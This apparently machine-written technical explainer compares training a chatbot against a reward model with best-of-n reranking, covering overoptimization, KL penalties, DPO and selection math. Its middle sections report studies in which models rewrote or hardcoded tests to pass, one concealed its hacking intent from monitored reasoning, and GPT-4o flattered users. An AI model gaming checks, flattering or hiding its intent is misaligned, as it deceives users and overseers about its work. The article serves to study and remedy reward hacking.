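# Trained policies and explicit search as two ways of using a learned reward model

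## Background: one reward model, two ways to use it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers build reward models because judging the qualities they want from a chatbot, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, requires careful human review, which is slow and expensive. A reward model predicts those human judgments, so it can score far more responses than people could review.

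Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. The first is to train the chatbot against it, adjusting the chatbot's weights until its responses tend to score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, the reward model is no longer needed, and the chatbot answers each question in a single attempt. The second is to leave the chatbot's weights alone and keep the reward model running. For each question, the chatbot writes several drafts, say sixteen, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the draft with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling or reranking. We call the two resulting systems the trained chatbot and the reranked chatbot.

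Both methods start from the same policy, which is a model that maps a situation (here a prompt) to a probability distribution over outputs. The base policy, written π0, is the chatbot before anyone applies the reward model to it. Training replaces π0 with a new policy π. Reranking leaves π0 in place, but the chatbot and its filter together have their own output distribution, which researchers can compare with π0 just as they would a trained model's.

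### From comparisons to scores

The standard training data for a reward model are comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers assume a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers response y1 to response y2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

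P(y1 preferred to y2, given x) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)))]

Suppose a user asks the chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the reward model scores one draft 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring draft with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 percent. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, which are about 4.5 to 1 here.

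During fitting, the labels are known and the scores are not, so training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for each comparison as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring draft and 1.70 if they chose the other. In the second case, the training step moves the two scores closer together.

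The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would predict the same 82 percent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets the overall level by shifting all scores so that answers written by the labellers average zero. But because each comparison concerns a single prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the predictions unchanged. The data therefore don't determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another. This doesn't affect reranking, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

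### Why the score is only a proxy

Developers want to raise the true reward, the quality that the score stands for, but they can only compute the proxy reward, the score itself. Differences between the two arise at several points, starting with the labels.

People disagree about which response is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing summaries agreed with the researchers about 73 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with one another at similar rates, about 65 percent on the hardest pairs and 80 percent on the easiest, though agreement rose to about 95 percent when they discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the project usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

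Some of these problems would remain even with perfect labelling. Preferences change over time and depend on framing. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that they can also be intransitive when the choice is complex, so a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A, B and C each get a single score, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Even a consistent labeller weighs helpfulness against honesty and harmlessness, and the score combines all three into one number.

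The number of comparisons also limits how much true reward a policy can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and carries no information about any others, whose expected reward is therefore the average. A policy can do no better than choose the best of the responses in the data that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, and the gain over the base policy is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. With p set to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling only from about 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

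The independence assumption is severe because it rules out learning about one response from a similar one, and that ability is the main reason for using a neural network. But the shape of the law still seems to hold for real networks. Aouad and colleagues report that it explains 97 to 99 percent of the variance in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

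Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one correct response out of four, where guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The best model averaged 84.1 percent across six domains, but it scored 66.3 percent on prompts with a precise instruction, such as a ban on the letter u. This accuracy is decent for judging ordinary text, but less reassuring when an optimizer will favor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

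Better reward modelling also cannot close the gap between what labellers prefer and what is actually good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that good ratings from the labellers who supplied the training data show only that the model fits those labellers, and that training gives it an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Most experiments set this problem aside by treating a larger "gold" reward model as the truth and training smaller proxies on comparisons it has labelled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. Using a gold model makes true reward easy to measure at every stage, but it replaces human judgement with something more regular.

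### Overoptimization, and how to measure the push

Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score first rises with the proxy score, then levels off and drops while the proxy score keeps rising.

A fall in true reward is a stronger finding than a gain smaller than the proxy score predicted. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then a response with proxy score s has an expected true reward of s · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 3 has a true reward of 1.5 on average. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better response on average, however far the selection goes. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the fall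 they measured. There must be another cause, such as noise with a different distribution, or scores that stop tracking true reward once optimization reaches unusual outputs. An output that the reward model scores far above its true reward is called an exploit.

Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized chatbot gets higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what users want. Lambert calls this a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That is right about the chatbot but less clear for the reward model, since a network that misjudges strange responses after training on ordinary ones is generalizing badly.

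His main example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated almost anything they told it. Part of the training signal came from a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that part outweighed the rest during training. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern.

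To say how far a system has been pushed, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between its output distribution and the base policy's:

KL(π ‖ π0) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y given x) / π0(y given x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that π0 would rarely give. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reranked chatbot kept writing drafts until one landed in the top-scoring tenth of what the base policy might write. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that the divergence for this sort of filter is the negative log of the probability of passing, so here it would be −log(0.1), or about 2.3 nats. Ten nats would correspond to a filter that passes about one draft in 22,000. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization it could typically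 train to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Divergence also limits the possible benefit. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward, regardless of its data. Together with the limit set by the data, this bound suggests letting K grow to roughly log(pM) and no further, since a smaller K wastes comparisons and a larger one mostly exposes the policy to the proxy's errors.

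KL divergence is still a crude measure of optimization. A chatbot that picked up a harmless verbal tic would move away from π0 without any change in either reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour a good deal and add very few nats. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although that is the use one would most like to make of it.

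### Direct and amortized optimization

The difference between the trained and the reranked chatbot is an example of the distinction between direct and amortized optimization, which Beren Millidge described in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022). Direct optimization computes a new answer for each situation by looking for the option that does best on some objective, as a chess program does when it explores possible continuations before every move. Amortized optimization learns a map from situations to answers in advance, then applies it. According to Millidge, the searching chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortized player would have to learn from millions of games.

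Millidge's own equations came from statistics and confused some readers; a commenter objected that one of them compared distributions over different sets of variables. The commenter proposed something simpler, and it is the better starting point. With the dependence on the situation x written out, direct optimization is

g(x) = the y in A that minimizes L(x, y)

where g is the whole system, A is the set of actions it can examine, and L is a loss, low for good actions. Amortized optimization is

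g(x) = f(x; φ̂), where φ̂ minimizes the average of L(y, f(x; φ)) over the pairs (x, y) in a dataset D

Here f is a function, such as a neural network, with adjustable parameters φ, and L now measures how far f's output is from the recorded answer y.

The reranked chatbot fits the direct equation. A is the set of sixteen drafts, L is the reward model's score with the sign flipped, and more computation means a larger A. The trained chatbot fits less neatly, because it has no dataset of correct answers to learn from. Another commenter, who gave RLHF and rejection sampling with one reward model as an example of Millidge's contrast, noticed this mismatch and suggested training the chatbot to imitate the winning drafts from reranking.

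The repair is not strictly necessary. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, allows for two kinds of training loss. One compares the model's output with a known solution, and the other feeds the output straight into the objective. With the second kind, training the chatbot means finding

φ̂ = the φ that maximizes the average of r(x, y) over prompts x in D and responses y drawn from the policy π(· given x; φ)

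Whichever loss the developers choose, the reward r helps determine φ̂ during training, and the trained chatbot doesn't use r when it acts. Amos defines a fully amortized model as one that maps the context to a solution without accessing the objective. The trained chatbot is an amortized policy in this sense. The reranked chatbot performs explicit search, generating candidates when it acts and choosing among them by score.

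The word "amortized" comes from statistics, where it describes spreading computation over many uses. In variational inference, a statistician approximates the probable hidden causes of an observation by tuning the parameters of a simpler distribution. Older, iterative methods repeat this tuning for every observation. Amortized inference instead trains one function to map any observation to the parameters, so most of the computation happens during training and each later use requires little. It became prominent with the variational autoencoder, a neural network introduced in 2013 that compresses and reconstructs data. In an example from Amos, the learned function handles a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

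In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) had already applied the distinction to systems that act. They classified standard policy-gradient training, which nudges a policy toward actions that earned reward, as amortized, and planning algorithms as iterative. The two objectives differ only in that the iterative one covers the present situation, while the amortized one averages over a dataset of situations. Parameters that do best on average may therefore not do best in the present situation. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), makes the same point about inference, where amortized estimates are generally worse than iterative ones.

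Millidge also maps the distinction onto the one between agents that plan with a model of their environment and agents that do not. This mapping is unhelpful for chatbots, because the reranked chatbot has only drafts and a scoring function, with no model of the world to plan with. It is a direct optimizer only because it evaluates the objective before it answers.

Readers have also questioned the boundary between direct and amortized optimization. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, treats the two types as ends of a spectrum. One commenter there observed that a language model set to emit its single most probable next token is also taking a maximum. That is true, but the maximum is over the model's own output probabilities and involves no reward model, so the objection mostly shows that "maximizes something" is too loose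 a test. A comment on Millidge's post raises a stronger objection. Millidge had argued that with unlimited computation a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one only arrives at the best possible summary of its training data. The commenter replied that reinforcement learning generates its own data, so extra computation allows more exploration, and the policy can learn any unwanted solution that the exploration finds.

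The reranked chatbot uses the reward model on every question, but it can only return answers that the unchanged base policy could generate. The trained chatbot no longer uses the reward model after training, though thousands of updates may have moved it far from where it started. It is therefore not obvious which of them, if either, has the reward model as its objective, or how each goes wrong when the reward model is imperfect.

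## How training builds a reward model's scores into a policy

Training against a reward model consists of many small updates to the chatbot's weights. In the earlier example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The chatbot writes four answers, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 1.0. The training program then changes the weights to make the first answer, which scored above average, slightly more probable and the last two, which scored below it, slightly less. It discards the answers and their scores, then repeats this on new prompts with the updated chatbot.

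### The arithmetic of one update

Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods. On a given prompt, the chatbot's expected score is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible responses y. The gradient of this sum, written ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it fastest:

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of r(y) ∇log π(y)

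The last step uses the fact that ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). This replaces a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute, with an average that can be estimated from a few sampled responses. The term ∇log π(y) is the change to the chatbot's weights that would make response y more probable, and it depends only on the chatbot. The reward model supplies the number r(y) that multiplies this change. The calculation doesn't depend on how r(y) was produced, so a person could supply the scores instead.

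Subtracting the same constant from every score on a prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities must still sum to one. Most algorithms use this freedom to compare each draft with an average. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, give the version in a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which multiplies ∇log π(y) by the draft's "advantage":

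A = (score of the draft − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The four answers about the wine stain have advantages of about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Adding the same constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change the advantages, so it doesn't matter that the comparison data leave the level of the scores on each prompt undetermined.

An update can reinforce a response only if the policy has generated it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's own outputs on the training prompts. They also prove that training becomes very slow when those outputs all get similar scores, however accurate the reward model is.

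After the last update, the scores affect the chatbot only through the accumulated weight changes, each computed for one set of drafts. The chatbot's behavior on a new prompt depends on how those changes generalize, and the reward model does not score the new response.

### The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

Maximizing the expected score alone would give a strange chatbot. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that the best policy by this standard always gives the single highest-scoring response. This would hold even for a perfect reward model. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and train the chatbot to maximize

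J(π) = average of r(y) under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π0)

where τ sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π0(y))] = −τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/τ))]

The quantity π0(y) exp(r(y)/τ) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

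π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Substituting this into the line above gives

J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in this form, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same π* by setting the derivative of J to zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the argument also works for an agent that takes many actions in a row, with whole sequences of states and actions in place of y.

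The policy π* is the tilted distribution. To see what τ does, suppose the base policy has only two answers to the wine question. It gives a mediocre answer that scores 0.5 90 percent of the time and a good answer that scores 2.0 the other 10 percent. Tilting multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(1.5/τ). With τ at 1, the good answer's probability rises from 10 to 33 percent. With τ at 0.5 it rises to 69 percent, and with τ at 0.1 it is close to 100 percent. An answer that the base policy never gives has probability zero under π* at every τ.

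### The policy as a posterior, and as a reward model

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy π0 is the prior, exp(r(y)/τ) is the strength of the evidence in favour of response y, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With τ at 1, tilting multiplies each text's probability by its chance of being inoffensive and rescales, which gives the base policy's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. A smaller τ gives the same evidence more weight, as if it were counted more than once.

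Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model fit this reading less well, because a preference between two answers is not evidence about any fact. With τ at 1, a score gap of 1.5 multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the better answer by about 4.5, which matches the labeller's odds of preferring it, but the comparison data don't show that 1 is the right value. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on settings like this one. Their account also doesn't explain why the average reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

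The Bayesian reading is more useful for separating the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Training approximates the tilted distribution by adjusting weights, as in variational inference. Filtering or reweighting the base policy's outputs at inference time can approximate the same distribution by sampling. A bad result can mean either that the target was wrong, because the score doesn't capture what people want, or that the method failed to reach it.

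The formula can also be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π*(y given x) / π0(y given x)] + τ log Z(x)

At the optimum, the log-ratio between the trained and the base policy equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the example with τ at 1, the good answer's probability rose from 10 to 33 percent and the other's fell from 90 to 67. The two log-ratios differ by 1.5, which is the gap between the scores. Someone with both policies' weights could therefore recover the reward model's rankings without the reward model.

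*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns this into a training method, usually called DPO. The unknown constant τ log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the log-ratios can stand in for the scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(τ log[π(y1)/π0(y1)] − τ log[π(y2)/π0(y2)]))]

DPO adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the labellers' recorded choices probable under this formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. τ log(π/π0) is called the implicit reward. Any policy has one, however it was trained, because every policy is the tilted distribution for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. The implicit reward matches the developers' reward model only when the policy is at or near the optimum.

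### Why a real run misses the ideal

The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a network shares its weights across all prompts and responses. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the possible consequences when the reward is pass or fail. The ideal policy is then the base policy with its failing outputs removed and the relative frequencies of the others preserved. If the network can't represent that policy, a small τ makes passing matter far more than preserving frequencies, and the reachable policies that pass almost every time are ones that repeat a few safe outputs. Training can therefore remove most of the base policy's variety, despite a penalty meant to preserve it. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

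Sampling is another obstacle. Suppose an excellent answer has a base probability of one in a million and a score high enough to dominate the tilted distribution. A training run that samples a few hundred thousand drafts will probably never produce that answer, so no update will reinforce it directly. Developers also often stop training well before the objective has levelled off.

These shortfalls make it harder to diagnose a trained chatbot's faults. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) considers policies that repeat themselves more than human writers do. It splits the excess into the distance between the trained policy and π*, and the distance between π* and human writing. More data and a larger network may shrink the first, but the second would remain even after perfect training. The split only defines the two parts, and observing the repetition isn't enough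 to tell which one is responsible.

### How training overoptimizes

A run that stops short of π* can still raise the score a long way, and the reward model's errors then start to matter. At the start, the chatbot's drafts resemble the responses that labellers compared, and the scores are about as accurate as they were in tests. Each update moves the chatbot towards drafts that scored well. By 10 nats, the base policy would hardly ever write the chatbot's typical response, so a dataset of the base policy's responses would contain very few like it. The reward model now extrapolates when it scores such responses, and the updates favour whichever ones it overrates.

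The policy gradient then magnifies any exploit that appears in the sampled drafts. If each update uses 32 prompts with eight drafts each, an exploit that occurs once in a thousand drafts will appear about once every four updates. If the prompt is hard and the other seven drafts fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives the exploit an advantage of about 2.6. The update makes the exploit more probable, so it appears sooner the next time and is reinforced again. Because the weights are shared, it also becomes more probable on prompts where the chatbot has never produced it.

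Wu and Tang saw this happen in two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions, but didn't tell them to. For about ten updates, the models rewrote the tests in many drafts but failed because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. They then mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about the 25th update, they replaced the tests with print statements that always pass, and this exploit came to dominate. The same pattern appeared in all five runs with each model.

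The relapse seems to have happened because reward from correct solutions was scarce. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, though the weaker Llama model did. When Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, the exploit took over sooner.

### Countdown-Code: from one task to another

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an exploit learned on one task carries over to another. In the paper's task, a model must combine several given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives two Python files, a solution and a test, and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as hacking when it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

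In one problem, the goal was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 175 instead and changed the target in the file to match. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test so that it always returned "True".

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on the task by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then repeated the experiment after a common preparatory step, training the models to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2 percent) passed by hacking. After this step, the models still hacked at a rate near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, to 96 percent when it gave its most probable output and 85 percent when it sampled normally. Llama-3.1-8B stayed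 near zero after the same training.

For the second task, they gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and showed them up to three of the tests. A separate language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had exploited them. The share judged exploitative rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent after both stages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rates on harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, reached 10 to 14 percent.

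The models also used a different exploit on HumanEval, mostly writing the expected answers into their code instead of rewriting the tests. For example, one function was supposed to find a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. Both visible tests expected 1, and the trained model's code returned 1. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The change of method supports this conclusion, but the new problems differed only modestly from the earlier ones, since they came in the same two-file format with a prompt that again tied the reward to passing the test. Agreement between the judge and human annotators was also only moderate to substantial.

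The proxy in Countdown-Code is a test script rather than a model fitted to data. The experiment therefore shows how reinforcement spreads an exploit, but not how a learned reward model fails on text unlike its training data.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty should in principle limit such failures by penalizing unfamiliar responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail, depending on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed. They write the score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

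Suppose the error has a heavy tail, with the probability that it exceeds t equal to 1/t³. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises its expected score by about 10 points. Its divergence from the base policy is roughly 0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead gives responses with errors above a million 0.001 percent of the time gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Using still larger errors can make the gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small, so no weight on the penalty prevents this. If the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence this small leaves the policy's true reward no better than the base policy's.

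With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same change requires about 10 nats of KL divergence to gain 10 points at either threshold. Rarer responses score higher, but the divergence needed to make them more likely rises in proportion. The type of tail also matters for the tilted distribution. Its normalizing constant Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/τ), which is infinite at every τ for heavy-tailed scores, so the ideal policy that the penalty is supposed to define doesn't exist.

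Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering τ raises the true reward of the optimal policy without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. But independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the scores are exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, so selecting for the highest scores does not increase the true reward.

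The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores and low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary KL penalty. They also didn't find heavy tails in the reward models they examined. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 chatbot responses. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. No search can cover all possible sequences, but this evidence suggests that heavy tails didn't cause the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on the true reward, so that the features that wrongly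 raise the score also make responses worse.

### Remedies and their measured limits

A KL penalty works best against exploits that the base policy almost never produces. A policy that always gives response y has a KL divergence of −log π0(y) nats from the base policy π0. This is 13.8 nats if y has a base probability of one in a million, but only 2.3 nats if it has a base probability of one in ten.

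Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted any test function the model defined, provided it ran without an error. Before this training, the model never used this loophole. After training without a KL penalty, it used the loophole in 42 to 55 percent of responses, depending on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), and in 54 percent when that prompt forbade it. Adding a standard KL penalty brought the rate to zero, but accuracy under the training prompt reached only 40.7 percent, compared with 38.0 before training and 45.4 without the penalty.

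They then applied the penalty under the model's default prompt while training on the task under a different one. Hacking stayed at or below 0.2 percent, and accuracy reached 44.2 percent. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6.3 points without the penalty, but the differences in hacking are far too large for such variation to explain.

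*ARMOR* (2026) reports a less favourable case. It resumed training from the point where overoptimization had begun, using KL penalties of various strengths to keep the model close to its best version so far. None of them kept training stable while the model continued to improve. The paper's explanation is that the penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy but does not stop the model from losing good outputs. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already uses them.

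Early stopping limits the divergence without a penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, they yield a higher proxy reward but no more true reward. But developers need some measure of true reward during training, such as fresh human ratings, to choose the stopping point well. Training can also stop too early for the model to be useful. In Wu and Tang's runs, a model stopped just before the exploit took over would still have solved few of the problems.

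Developers can also make the score harder to exploit by training several reward models and using their average or lowest score, so that an exploit has to work on more than one. If each of three models had an independent 5 percent chance of overrating some odd response, all three would overrate it only once in 8,000 cases. But reward models trained on the same comparisons are not independent. If the labellers liked flattery, all three models will score it highly, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the score is reliable.

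Retraining the reward model addresses the drift directly. Developers collect comparisons between the current chatbot's responses, in which labellers can mark down any exploit they recognize, then refit the reward model and continue training. Each round requires new labels, and the chatbot can find new exploits before the next. The method also depends on labellers disliking the exploit. In the GPT-4o episode, more clicks from users might well have rewarded flattery again.

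Developers who can detect an exploit can act on it before the update. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked solutions from the imitation data, and hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Lowering the reward for detected hacks, without changing the data, also worked, but less completely. As they increased this penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero.

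Wu and Tang built a detector by comparing the model's internal activations on pairs of sentences that differed in whether they described taking a shortcut. They then penalized drafts whose activations were closer to those for the shortcut sentences. They report that the penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than altering the activations while the model wrote. One risk of such penalties is that they also reward drafts that escape detection. Khalifa and colleagues cite experiments in which o3-mini, under stronger optimization pressure, kept hacking at high rates but stopped revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

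## Best-of-n sampling: choosing among finished drafts

In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n drafts independently from the unchanged base policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Because the drafts are independent, a developer with enough hardware can generate them all at once. But sixteen drafts still take about sixteen times the computation of one, plus sixteen runs of the reward model, for every question.

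The system also keeps nothing from one question to the next. If the reranked chatbot returns an exploit to one user, the next user's drafts still come from the same base policy, whereas training would have reinforced the exploit. Excellent answers aren't reinforced either, so the system has to find them again each time.

An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-16 can therefore make an answer at most 16 times more likely, whereas training has no such limit. With best-of-16, an answer that the base policy gives once in a million drafts will make up at most 16 in a million responses, however high its score, and an answer with base probability zero will never appear.

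### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which draft wins. Researchers can therefore replace each score with its percentile among the base policy's possible drafts, a number u between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile, so all n drafts land below a given u with probability u^n. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·u^(n−1). With 16 drafts, the winner's percentile averages 16/17, or about 0.94, and the winner is in the top tenth 81 percent of the time.

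*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the resulting output distribution for continuous outputs without tied scores:

π_n(y) = n · u(y)^(n−1) · π0(y)

The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of log(π_n/π0) over the winners, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

KL(π_n ‖ π0) = log n − (n−1)/n

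The formula gives 0.64 nats for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. After the first few drafts, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many drafts. Best-of-n sampling would therefore need about 60,000 drafts per question to reach about 10 nats, the point at which OpenAI's training runs typically began to lose true reward.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the exact KL divergence from the base policy only when no two drafts can be the same, but a language model can write the same draft twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is then only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and one scores higher. With many drafts, the system returns the better output almost every time, so its divergence is close to log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a larger n cannot raise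 it above that. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

The formula is nearly exact when drafts are rarely duplicated. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For 1,000 drafts, this bound is small only if δ is far below one in a million, which is likely for an answer of several paragraphs but not for a yes-or-no answer.

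### Approximating the tilted distribution without training

Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring draft. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a variant that picks one of the n drafts at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the draft's score and τ is a temperature. Suppose four drafts about the wine stain score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. With τ at 1, soft best-of-n returns the first draft 55 percent of the time, the second 20 percent, and each of the others 12 percent. With τ at 0.25, it returns the first 98 percent of the time. As τ approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At very large τ, it picks among the drafts almost uniformly, which is nearly the same as sampling one draft from the base policy.

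The weights exp(r/τ) also define the tilted distribution, the policy that an ideal training run with a KL penalty would reach. The base policy produces drafts in proportion to π0(y), and the selection rule multiplies this by exp(r(y)/τ). The output distribution therefore converges to the tilted distribution as n grows with τ fixed, even though the chatbot's parameters have not changed. With few drafts, the approximation can be poor. If the tilted distribution makes some answer 1,000 times more likely than the base policy does, soft best-of-n needs at least 1,000 drafts to produce that answer as often.

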